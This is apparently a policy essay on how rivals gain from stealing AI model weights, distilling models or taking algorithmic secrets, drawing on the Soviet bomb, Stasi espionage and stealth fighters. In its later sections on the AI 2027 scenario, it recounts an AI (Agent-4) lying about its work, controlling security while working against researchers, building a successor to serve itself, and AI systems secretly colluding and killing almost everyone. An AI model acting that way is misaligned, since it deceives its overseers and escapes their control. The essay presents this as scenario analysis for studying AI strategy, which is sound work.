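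The Chinese embassy in Washington also rejected the September advisory, and none of the six companies immediately responded to it, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). Alibaba hadn't responded to Anthropic's accusation in June either. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, defended distillation as a widely used way to compress models. He is right about the technique, but his defense doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts.

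K3 is also evidence that Moonshot can do a lot on its own. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and in blind tests developers preferred it to every leading American model for coding the visible part of websites. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes several unconventional techniques in its design, including a special form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate different parts of a text. Moonshot wouldn't have learned how to build these techniques from Claude's answers. Moonshot says K3 still trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, according to CyberScoop.

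Distillation differs from weight theft in a few other ways, most importantly that the developer can interfere with it. Anthropic's shutdown in June cut off everyone who was learning from Fable 5, but would not have affected a stolen copy. Developers can also make their models' answers less useful to anyone they suspect of distillation, by limiting how deeply the model reasons or secretly switching the customer to a weaker model. The agencies recommend both, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

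However, distillation carries less legal risk than stealing weights. Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model "is not exporting the model." He mentioned the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, as one way to update export controls. A company that breaks Anthropic's terms of service may lose its accounts, but a state caught stealing weights risks retaliation, as China does in *AI 2027*.

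Access to a model is useful even to a company that doesn't train on its answers. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. In a takeoff, such access could be more valuable than the training data, because a customer using a model that is good at AI research would get some of the same speedup as a company that stole the weights. But the developer could cut off access at any time, and until then could read the customer's research.

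### Models that outsiders can't query

Distillation works only on models that a rival can query. The Alibaba campaign ran while only selected partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it ended before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic argued in its letter that distillation helps China reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. If so, the help was presumably indirect, because the fraudulent accounts would have been querying weaker models.

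Distillation can still give rivals some of an unreleased model's ability. Developers often train cheaper public models on the outputs of their best internal ones, so a company that distills the public model is indirectly learning from the internal one. How close its copy comes to the internal model depends on how much ability the developer chose to pass on. A developer worried about hacking or AI research could leave those skills out of the public model.

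In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, so DeepCent cannot get access to it as a customer, legitimately or not. It could try to steal records of the model's work instead. At four bytes a token, 29 billion tokens would take up about 115 gigabytes, roughly a seventeenth the size of a two-terabyte model. DeepCent would still have to train a model on the stolen records.

### Algorithmic secrets

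Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This is close to the threefold yearly gain Aschenbrenner assumes.

At that rate, a month's discoveries improve efficiency by about 9%. A rival that learns only one month's secrets gains very little, but one with a steady source inside the leading company may never fall far behind in methods. Old secrets also lose value as rivals discover the same things or publish something better.

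Limiting the data that leaves a datacenter does little to protect secrets, because the most valuable secrets from a given month may fit in a kilobyte. If a developer restricted the connection so much that two terabytes took three months to get out, one kilobyte would still get out in about four thousandths of a second. Secrets might also get out without the connection. Dean thinks around 1,000 employees at a leading company know enough about its methods to reproduce secrets from memory, and a competitor could hire one of them.

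Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways methods could leak, many of which don't involve hacking. The experts they consulted rated the risks from people as highly feasible whether the attacker was an amateur or a leading state. An employee may also accidentally reveal something in a conference talk or over dinner.

The main defense is to divide up knowledge so that few people know the whole method. At the two highest levels of protection, companies might have to put researchers in isolated facilities and restrict their travel and conversations, perhaps with government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does. A company might therefore protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2. That could be sensible, but a state that failed to get the weights would then find the methods easier to steal.

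A rival's gain from stolen methods depends on its compute. Suppose training a leading model costs $1 billion with the best methods and almost $3 billion with methods a year older. A government or large company that steals the newer methods saves nearly $2 billion. A criminal group that steals them and has $10 million can train a model that would otherwise have cost it almost $30 million, but it can still afford only a hundredth of the leader's training run. If the group stole the weights instead, it could use the leading model at once. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, $10 million would pay for more than two trillion tokens.

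China is much closer to the first case than the second, so secrets are a better substitute for weights when the rival is China than when it is a terrorist group. Secrets take longer to help than weights do, because most methods are useful only when the rival next trains a model. But a better way of running models, or of doing the last stage of training, could help within weeks.

Dean expects China to protect its own secrets only lightly until it steals the weights in early 2027. While China is about six months behind, its discoveries are unlikely to help the United States, and its companies gain more from sharing with one another. Once the theft brings China close to the lead, it has more reason to keep secrets from American spies and its own researchers.

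### Independent work and published models

A rival can also wait for someone to publish a good model, which it can retrain and run as freely as a stolen one. But published models are older than the leader's best, and since everybody can get them, they don't give the rival an advantage over other followers.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. That is in line with Epoch AI's figure of four months for open-weight models and 80,000 Hours' figure of six and a half months for Chinese models. The three figures come from different tests and cover different groups of models, so the differences between them aren't evidence of a trend.

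None of these figures measures independent work alone. A Chinese company that releases a model four months after an American one may have used its own ideas, the outputs of American models, stolen methods and smuggled chips. If the United States blocked distillation completely, the lag would presumably grow, but nobody knows by how much. The agencies think distillation is central to Chinese AI, while the Commerce Ministry credits years of basic research. K3's unusual design gives the ministry's claim some support, since it shows that at least one Chinese company can do more than imitate.

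Open-weight models may also make it harder to stop distillation. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so developers don't need access to Claude or GPT. Anyone who holds a teacher's weights can query it without limit, and its developer can't cut them off. A ban on distilling closed models would then slow followers less, unless the open models had themselves depended on closed ones.

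| Route | What the rival gets | How soon it can use it | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen weights | The model itself, released or not | Once it has the model running | Most of the methods, and later versions |
| Distillation | Part of the ability of a model it can query | After weeks of collection and further training | Pretraining, the model's design, and anything the developer keeps in-house |
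| Algorithmic secrets | The ability to train better models | Usually after its next training run | Chips, data and a finished model |
| Published weights | A complete but older model | Once it has the model running | The abilities of the newest models |
| Its own research | A model and the know-how to improve it | After the measured lag, often with help from the other routes | Nothing, but it arrives late |

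### How much time a theft would save

Stealing a released model saves China at most the public lag, minus the time it needs to get the copy running. Stealing a model before release can save up to the public lag plus the leader's internal head start, minus the same setup time. Suppose the public lag is four months and the American company uses its model in-house for two months before releasing it. China would then release an equally good model six months after the American one was ready. If China stole the model as soon as it was ready and needed a month to get it running, it would save five months. The theft saves less if Chinese companies also hold back their best models, because they would have had an equally good one in-house before releasing it.

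There is much less public evidence about the internal head start than about the public lag. The Mythos case suggests a head start of at least a couple of months. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 to ordinary customers in June. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before April, and Fable 5 may not have been as good at everything. But this is a single case involving an unusually dangerous model, and a less risky one might have been released sooner.

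Governments can lengthen the head start too. The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from the public for 18 days, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners four days before the government lifted the controls. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on the day those partners got Mythos 5 back. These delays were short, but a government more worried about distillation or a model's capabilities might order much longer ones.

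Competition discourages companies from holding back their best models. The leading American companies are so close together that one that kept its best model in-house for a year would lose customers to the others. It would be more willing to accept that loss if the model sped up its own research enough to put it well ahead of them. The head start is therefore likely to grow at the same time as stolen weights become more useful.

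The table uses illustrative figures to show how much this could matter. The last column is the time saved multiplied by the leader's speed.

| Situation | Public lag | Internal head start | Time to get the copy running | Time saved | Leader's speed | Equivalent ordinary progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close race, quick releases | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 5 months | 1.5 | 7.5 months |
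| Leader keeps its model in-house | 4 months | 6 months | 1 month | 9 months | 5 | 45 months |
| Fast takeoff, and followers speed up too | 1 month | 3 months | 1 month | 3 months | 10 | 30 months |

In the third row, the theft saves less time than in the first but gains the thief four times as much progress. So a four-month public lag is good evidence that stealing a released model in 2026 would add little, but poor evidence of how much a theft would add during a takeoff.

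*AI 2027* is closest to the second row. OpenBrain has an automated coder in January 2027, and its American competitors release something approaching it in July. If Chinese companies had to wait for those releases and then needed four more months, they would have a similar model in November, a month before OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1,000. Instead, China steals Agent-2 in February and has it running by about April. The theft saves around seven months, mostly because OpenBrain never released the model. It would save less if China's own research had sped up in the meantime, or if its spies had passed on enough for it to train a similar model.

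Secrets, unlike distillation, become more valuable as research speeds up. A month's discoveries at the historical pace improve efficiency by 9%, but at 25 times that pace they would cut the compute needed for a given result about ninefold. One well-placed spy in August 2027 could therefore be worth more to a rival than years of espionage before the takeoff.

The rival would still have to train a model with those methods. If that took three months, a leader that stayed at 25 times normal speed would make more than six years of ordinary progress in that time. The leader would make only about a year and a half of progress if the rival stole a model and got it running in three weeks. China could shorten the training run by improving a model it already had with the new methods, and a stolen Agent-2 would be a good starting point.

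## What past technology theft shows

Nobody can yet measure how much a stolen model would help a rival in a takeoff, but historians and economists have studied what states gained from stealing other technology. The best-documented cases are the Soviet atomic bomb, East German industrial espionage and Chinese copying of American fighter jets.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report concluding that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. President Roosevelt heard about the report that month and told his science adviser to go ahead. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet government did nothing with it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation. The two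 governments had much the same information in 1941, yet the first Soviet test came four years after the first American one.

The most valuable information came later from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. He told the Soviets about a property of plutonium that they couldn't measure because they had no samples, and gave them a rather detailed description of the bomb the Americans dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb used that design. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway they copied it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

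Estimates of the time saved are rough:

- Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from that November.
- The Federation of American Scientists gives about two years for all the atomic spies together, "according to some estimates."
- Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved "months or even years," according to a summary of his book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

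The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the United States did. If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, it shortened what would have been a lag of five to six years by between a fifth and a third.

Stolen designs couldn't shorten the Soviet bomb project by much more, because the Soviets still needed uranium and plutonium. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where its uranium would come from. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Problems with the first plutonium reactor shut it down for a year, and the original target of 1947 slipped to 1949. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in a German town had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Dean's lower estimate of the time saved by everything Fuchs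 passed on was also about a year, though the two savings may not have shortened the whole project equally.

The Soviet Union didn't fall further behind the US after it had used what Fuchs supplied. In 1948 he passed on an early American concept for a hydrogen bomb, which Beria's officials showed to one group of physicists but not to another. The first hydrogen bomb design the Soviets tested, in August 1953, came from Andrei Sakharov, a member of the group that hadn't seen it. It yielded 400 kilotons, compared with 10 megatons for the hydrogen device the US had tested nine months earlier. In November 1955 the Soviets tested a two-stage bomb, the type that can be made almost arbitrarily powerful. That put them three years behind the US, compared with four for the first atomic bomb. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the evidence indicates they worked out the two-stage design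 themselves.

But the American arsenal was growing so fast that a shorter lag didn't narrow the gap in weapons. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the US for most of the 1950s, while the American total passed 20,000 by 1960. Similarly, in *AI 2027* the theft shortens China's lag without narrowing the gap in capability.

On the whole, the Soviet case supports the view that theft is secondary. Stolen information ended the American nuclear monopoly a year or two early, but the Soviet Union kept competing because it had excellent physicists and a government willing to devote a devastated economy's resources to the bomb. The case is a good example of the value of secrets to a rival that already has the resources to use them.

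### East Germany's twenty years of spying

Other Soviet thefts were less useful. Stolen industrial technology often led the Soviet Union into technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). Individual successes and failures don't clearly show whether spying benefits a country overall, but economists have used the archives of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, to estimate its effect on a whole economy.

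Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists the dates, sources and keywords for 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West delivered between 1968 and 1989. They used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industries, then tested whether an East German industry that had received more stolen information, relative to its output, closed more of the productivity gap with its West German counterpart over the next three years. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital. An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), explains the method in detail.

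The Stasi may have spied most on industries that were about to fall behind, or on those about to catch up, and either would distort the result. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the flow of information they could predict from informants already active in 1970, and again using the information lost when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger estimates than the main one, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also tested 18 other developed economies, which never received the Stasi's material, and found no effect across the group as a whole.

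In the published version, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The 2017 version puts the West German lead in 1989 at 189%, so East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry. Applying the 13.3% reduction to that figure gives about 30% without espionage.

*Stealing trade secrets* (American Economic Association, 2020) puts the return on East Germany's spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year, which is large for a spy service. But the spying closed only a small part of the productivity gap with West Germany, and the estimate isn't very stable. The 2017 version of the study implies that spying raised East Germany's relative productivity by about 6%, while the published version implies about 15%.

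West Germany's lead across all industries was 210% in 1972, rose to 235% in 1979 and fell to 189% in 1989. In computers and electronics it grew from 376% to 416%, even though about two-thirds of the items stolen by the Stasi that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry concerned this one. They calculate that the lead would have reached 562% without the spying. Twenty years of theft slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West in the fastest-moving industry, but did not stop it.

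The Stasi also supplied secrets steadily, averaging more than 8,600 items a year, which should have helped more than a single theft. In 1986 the manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and within two years informants had delivered both the manufacturing technology and a chip. East German companies could make such requests for years and still lost ground in electronics.

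Some of the detailed results are more encouraging for a thief in China's position. Stolen information helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. The estimated effect in the closest quarter of cases was six times as large as in the third quarter, and in the furthest quarter it wasn't distinguishable from zero. East German engineers presumably needed to know an industry well to use what the spies brought them. Chinese AI companies are only months behind American ones, so they should be able to use most of what they steal.

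Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The same effect would hurt an AI project once the thefts stopped, as they do for DeepCent when the Americans catch its last spy in August 2027.

*The benefits of industrial espionage*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, warns that East Germany had a planned economy and faced a broad trade embargo. But the embargo makes the case more relevant to AI, since export controls also keep China from buying the best equipment for using what it steals. The case fairly strongly supports the view that theft alone doesn't decide who leads.

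### Stealth fighters

People who want AI companies to improve their security often point to the F-35, an American stealth fighter. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, said in his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the US spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property alone. Chinese hackers got many of the plans by first breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain. Ladish showed the F-35 beside a Chinese "copycat fighter."

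This is good evidence that a state can steal something the US government badly wanted to protect, but much weaker evidence of how good the copy is. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that copying advanced weapons has become so difficult that it no longer saves time or money. They contrast Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which was struggling to match American stealth fighters a century later.

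In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters, according to a passage from Gillis's article that appears in The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023). That is about 25 times the size of a two-terabyte AI model.

The Gillis blame the complexity of modern weapons. In War on the Rocks, they explain that a stealth fighter has so many interdependent parts that a tiny flaw in one can make the aircraft fail or show up on enemy radar. Engineers find these flaws through years of testing, and a blueprint doesn't contain everything they learn. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis add that China also lagged in engines and aerospace software. A 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

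The best objection to the Gillis' argument is that their standard for success is too high. Robert Farley, whose criticisms they answer in The Diplomat, points out that China trails the US in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. Judging what theft achieved would require comparing China's J-20 fighter with the one China would have built without theft. James Anderson, a former Pentagon official, thinks espionage saved China time and resources on the J-20, according to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter*. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) goes further and attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to its strategy of absorbing foreign technology, though it agrees that advanced systems are hard to copy.

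A country with strong industry can make up for worse copies by building more of them. National Security Journal's *China's J-20* notes that China now has many J-20s, even if each is less stealthy than the best Western jets.

This objection seriously weakens the claim that imitation saves nothing. It is less of a problem for the claim that theft hasn't closed the gap, since Anderson and MITRE don't say that it has. So the fighters also support the view that theft is secondary, though a rival that can't match the best weapon may still gain enough to be dangerous to the leader. Ladish's example is about whether China could take the plans, so it is compatible with the Gillis' argument about what China could build from them.

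### Why weights are not blueprints

The Gillis' main argument doesn't apply to a stolen model. Complexity protects a fighter jet because the thief has to reproduce thousands of parts precisely and could get any of them wrong. A model has far more parts, perhaps a trillion weights, but a computer copies each of them exactly, and the thief doesn't need to know what any of them does. The thief can also skip the years of testing, because the results are already in the weights.

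China already has datacenters and engineers who run large models, so getting a stolen model to run would not require anything like building a uranium industry. The four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests are therefore a poor guide to how long a thief would need to put a stolen model to use.

The theft of silkworm eggs may be a better precedent for the theft of weights. The American Economic Association recounts that in the sixth century, two monks smuggled eggs out of China for the Byzantine emperor Justinian. Silk factories soon appeared across the eastern Mediterranean, and China lost its monopoly. The Byzantines didn't need to understand how silkworms make silk, because the stolen eggs hatched into worms that could make it. This is the only case here in which a single theft was enough, and it supports the view that a leader has to protect the weights themselves.

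But Chinese silkworms weren't getting several times better every year. If they had been, Byzantium's stolen worms would soon have been outdated, and it would have had to breed better ones or steal again. In this respect an AI model is more like a nuclear bomb or a fighter jet, because the leader is already working on the next one. The Soviet Union developed its next generation of bombs with its own physicists, while East German electronics companies couldn't keep up even though they received new stolen material every week.

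| What the thief took | Does a copy work as it is? | What the thief still had to supply | Did it help with the next generation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb design | No | Uranium, reactors and a huge workforce | Partly, since a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off |
| Western industrial technology | Sometimes, when spies sent samples | Factories and skilled engineers | Not enough in electronics |
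| Stealth fighter designs | No | Engines, software and years of testing | Probably somewhat |
| Silkworm eggs | Yes | Mulberry leaves and workshops | It didn't need to |
| Model weights | Yes | Chips and software to run it | Possibly a great deal, if the model can do AI research |

None of these thefts gave the thief a research staff. The nearest precedent is American industrial espionage in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. According to a history that Glitz and Meyersson quote, American agents sought both machines and skilled workers who could run and maintain them. The US eventually overtook Britain to become the world's industrial leader, which the history credits to illicit borrowing from Europe. But the US also had a large and growing economy, so it is hard to say how much theft contributed. A stolen automated researcher would be both an exact copy of the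 technology and a skilled worker, and could start work within weeks.

The historical cases are therefore most informative about models that are useful but can't do much research. A state that steals such a model must still develop the next one itself, much as the Soviet Union had to develop the hydrogen bomb. The cases are less informative about Agent-2 and barely informative about Agent-4. The theft Aschenbrenner fears has no close precedent, so history can't show that he is wrong, but it offers little direct support for his view.

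## How a theft changes what the leader does

A theft also affects the lead by changing what the leader does next. In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to the theft of Agent-2 by tightening its control of OpenBrain, attacking DeepCent's computers and planning to give OpenBrain other companies' chips. By September, OpenBrain's remaining lead is so short that the company hesitates to stop using a model its own researchers distrust.

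### Retaliation and tighter control

The American cyberattacks in February achieve little because China has been expecting them. By then 40% of its AI compute is beside the Tianwan power plant, at the site with no outside network connections. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. In August the Pentagon plans physical attacks on Chinese datacenters as a last resort. American diplomats consider what an arms control treaty might look like, but the US government prefers to extend its lead, and China's own overtures fail.

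The government requires a security clearance for anyone working on OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans, some people with suspect political views and some employees who sympathize with AI safety, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. Losing these people doesn't slow research much, since AI already does most of it, but it probably makes the company less cautious.

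OpenBrain also lets Agent-4 run its cybersecurity, partly because it fears Chinese infiltration. When researchers begin to suspect Agent-4 of working against them, it is already guarding the company's network. The government might have demanded clearances without a theft, and Agent-4 would have been good at security anyway, so the loss of Agent-2 doesn't fully explain either change. But both show how measures that better protect a company against China can make it harder to notice or act on problems with its own AI.

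### What sabotage gains

Dean estimates how far each side's cyberattacks reduce the other's progress multiplier, assuming that OpenBrain doesn't slow down.

| Slowdown from sabotage | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepCent | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| OpenBrain | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

At first both sides hide their sabotage, because an undetected bug can disrupt research for weeks or months. Later they attack more openly. The victim also loses time defending itself, for example by checking a dataset many times for tampering.

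If DeepCent would otherwise stay two months behind, a 40% slowdown puts it about 12 days further behind each month. Chinese attacks set OpenBrain back about a day and a half a month. In August, however, American sabotage gains the US only about three days a month, and at that rate it would take ten months to make up for a one-month pause.

Dean bases the December figure partly on a poll in which he asked ten security professionals how much better American AI would have to be at hacking before sabotage would add a month to the US lead within three months. The answer was about 23 times, measured by the length of the hacking tasks the AI can do, and Dean treats this as a range of 10 to 50. He estimates that OpenBrain's AI is only four times better than DeepCent's in August but 50 times better in December.

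But he extrapolates those hacking abilities from the progress multipliers, and DeepCent's multiplier apparently already includes the effect of sabotage. The 40% is therefore no more reliable than the forecast of a very fast takeoff. One of his footnotes also contradicts the table. In the footnote, China reduces OpenBrain's August multiplier from 27.78 to 25, a 10% cut, but the table gives 3%. He may have applied DeepCent's slowdown to the wrong company.

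A leader that pauses also loses some of its ability to sabotage its rivals. In the ending of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, American attacks slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027, and the slowdown doesn't reach 40% until February 2028.

### Pooling the chips

In the same ending, the President carries out the contingency plan for compute in November, using the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five largest American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. Another 20% is in the United States but scattered among small clusters, needed for critical work, or too hard to secure.

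OpenBrain needs the pooled chips because it has just spent October training a less capable model while DeepCent caught up, so the pooling isn't a direct response to the theft. With a longer lead, OpenBrain could have trained that model without taking over anyone's datacenters.

The takeover is quick because the other companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a place in the combined project. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, argues that the political influence of the other big American AI companies would complicate nationalization. A three-month legal fight would give DeepCent enough time to catch up.

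Even with the extra chips, OpenBrain pulls ahead only slowly. In February 2028 its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, although DeepCent has a fifth of the compute and is under constant attack. If the 150 already includes a 40% slowdown, DeepCent's multiplier would have been 250 without it, higher than OpenBrain's. The two multipliers may have different baselines, but a government still shouldn't count on pooled compute to restore a lost lead within weeks.

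### Two months and the decision about Agent-4

In September OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and design a more transparent model. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October the dispute goes to a committee of company and government representatives. Opponents of a slowdown say it would give up the lead unless the US sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical attacks, or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

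In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. In 2030 a descendant of Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart kills almost everyone.

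In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers find that Agent-4 has been lying about its work and shut it down. Their first replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. In January 2028 they finish Safer-2, which they consider safe and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October 2027. Replacing Agent-4 therefore sets OpenBrain back about three months, which is longer than its two-month lead, and by December 2027 the two companies' models are about equally capable.

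Dean's multipliers imply that DeepCent would have been roughly seven months behind in August if it had never stolen Agent-2 and its research hadn't sped up. OpenBrain could then have spent three months building a safer model and still been about four months ahead, and even with a five-month lead it could have built that model and stayed ahead.

A longer lead would have let OpenBrain slow down with less risk of being overtaken, but the scenario gives less reason to think it would have done so. The lag is two months in both endings, so it can't explain why the votes differ. In the slowdown ending, the committee responds to public pressure and its own fear of Agent-4. The race ending of *AI 2027* follows what its authors found most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show how people might stay in control from the same starting point. In the online edition, they warn that this ending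 makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and isn't a plan they recommend.

In the race ending, the argument for continuing changes as the lead grows. In October the argument is that a two-month lead is too small to risk a slowdown, and in November it is that a three-month lead is a reason to refuse a treaty. A leader that races both when it might lose and when it is winning won't necessarily become more careful if its lead grows by another five months.

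The short lag makes both companies hurry, even in the slowdown ending. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, some people beg for more time to check whether the model is safe, but the company continues because DeepCent is so close behind. DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same faults as Agent-4. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method that sounds good to everyone in the room. The method fails, and DeepCent's next model secretly makes a deal with OpenBrain's model that betrays China.

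### When the rival has the same weights

A participant in an online exchange about theft and racing used a numerical example to argue that a leader can't safely pause once its rival has the same model. In the example, the leader has an AI that can automate 90% of AI research. At full speed, the leader needs four months to train a much better model and another four to reach something close to superintelligence. The rival has a copy of the weights but only a fifth of the compute, so each step would take it 20 months.

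Neither side knows exactly how long each step will take. The leader thinks each of its own steps will take between two and eight months, and each of the rival's between five and 80 months. It can't rule out losing, because its own steps could take eight months while the rival's take five. The rival is just as uncertain, and both are terrified of the other getting superintelligence first. Neither can prove that it is using half its compute for safety, so neither can trust the other's promise to do so.

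If the weights were secure, the rival would need 12 to 24 months just to build a model as good as the leader's current one. The participant adds the low end of this range to the five months and concludes that the leader would have 17 months instead of five. The leader could then spend half its compute on safety, finish in 16 months instead of eight, and still expect to be first. It would also have more time to negotiate.

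The participant counts the five months as the rival's time to superintelligence, but it covers only one of the rival's two steps. The table therefore doubles the figure to ten months.

| | Weights stolen | Weights secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader at full speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Leader with half its compute on safety | 16 months | 16 months |
| Rival, low estimate as given | 5 months | 17 months |
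| Rival, low estimate for both steps | 10 months | 22 months |
| Rival, central estimate | 40 months | 58 months |

On the low estimate, security gains the leader 12 months. But on the central estimate, even after a theft, the leader could spend half its compute on safety and still finish two years before the rival. The argument that the leader can't pause therefore depends on it planning for something close to the worst case.

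The example probably makes the worst case look too likely, though planning for it is understandable when the stakes are this high. Much of the uncertainty is about how hard the next model is to build, and that affects both sides. If a step takes the leader eight months, a rival with a fifth of the compute should need about 40 months. To win, the rival would have to find a shortcut or have far more chips than the leader thinks. The second is realistic for China, whose total compute is hard for outsiders to estimate.

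The result also depends heavily on the ratio of compute. The example gives the rival a fifth of the leader's compute, but *AI 2027* gives DeepCent half of OpenBrain's. At that ratio, the central estimate is that the rival would take 16 months for both steps. A leader that spends half its compute on safety would take just as long, so it would have no margin.

Another participant thought the important choice was when to introduce extreme security rather than whether to have it. They imagined a company building a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold, mainly for commercial reasons and with weak security. China steals it immediately. The US government then secures the company, but China's research is now much faster too, so the government races to build AI far smarter than people. If the security had been ready earlier, the US would have had a larger lead, a better negotiating position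 and probably more time before building it.

*AI 2027* follows almost this sequence, except that its model triples the pace of research instead of multiplying it by ten. It also supports the claim about negotiating position, at least on China's side. China asks for a treaty in August, when it is two months behind, and offers much more in November, when it is three months behind. The US refuses both times, so security may get a leader better terms, but only if the leader wants a deal.

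### Could a secure lead make the race worse?

The participant who disagreed in the same exchange suspected that security might make racing worse, but wasn't confident. A country that can't steal its rival's model also can't check how good that model is. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, but each thinks there is a 30% chance the other is well ahead. Each invests more to be safe, sees the other do the same, and invests more again. On this view, it might be best for the major powers to have access to each other's models.

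One proposal is to let rivals use the leader's model without giving them the weights. One objection is that a rival couldn't be sure it was getting the best model, or that the leader hadn't deliberately weakened it. Spies might resolve that doubt anyway, as they largely do for China in *AI 2027*. But China races in that story because it knows it is behind, so better information wouldn't have calmed it.

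The skeptic also compared the problem to counting nuclear weapons, which can reassure both sides. But counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you any, whereas a country that steals a model to inspect it can use that model to build a better one. Several thousand warheads are also about as useful as twice that many, while a country that stops improving its AI could fall decisively behind.

As of 2026, leading companies have kept buying chips and training larger models without claiming that they can stop a determined state from stealing them. This seems to fit poorly with a further argument, that companies would have less reason to race if they expected rivals to copy their models immediately.

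Hendrycks and colleagues warn that extreme security could itself lead a rival to escalate, and that warning is harder to dismiss. In *AI 2027*, after the Americans catch China's last spy, Chinese doves propose another attempt to steal the weights, perhaps by physically getting into a datacenter. The hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. In December of the slowdown ending, China considers war even though its AI is as good as OpenBrain's, because it expects to lose a race against a rival with five times its compute.

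A rival with fewer chips than the leader may feel desperate whether or not it can steal the weights. A theft could postpone that desperation for a few months, but in *AI 2027* it also gives the Americans a reason to attack China's project. The scenario doesn't clearly support leaving weights easier to steal in order to keep the peace.

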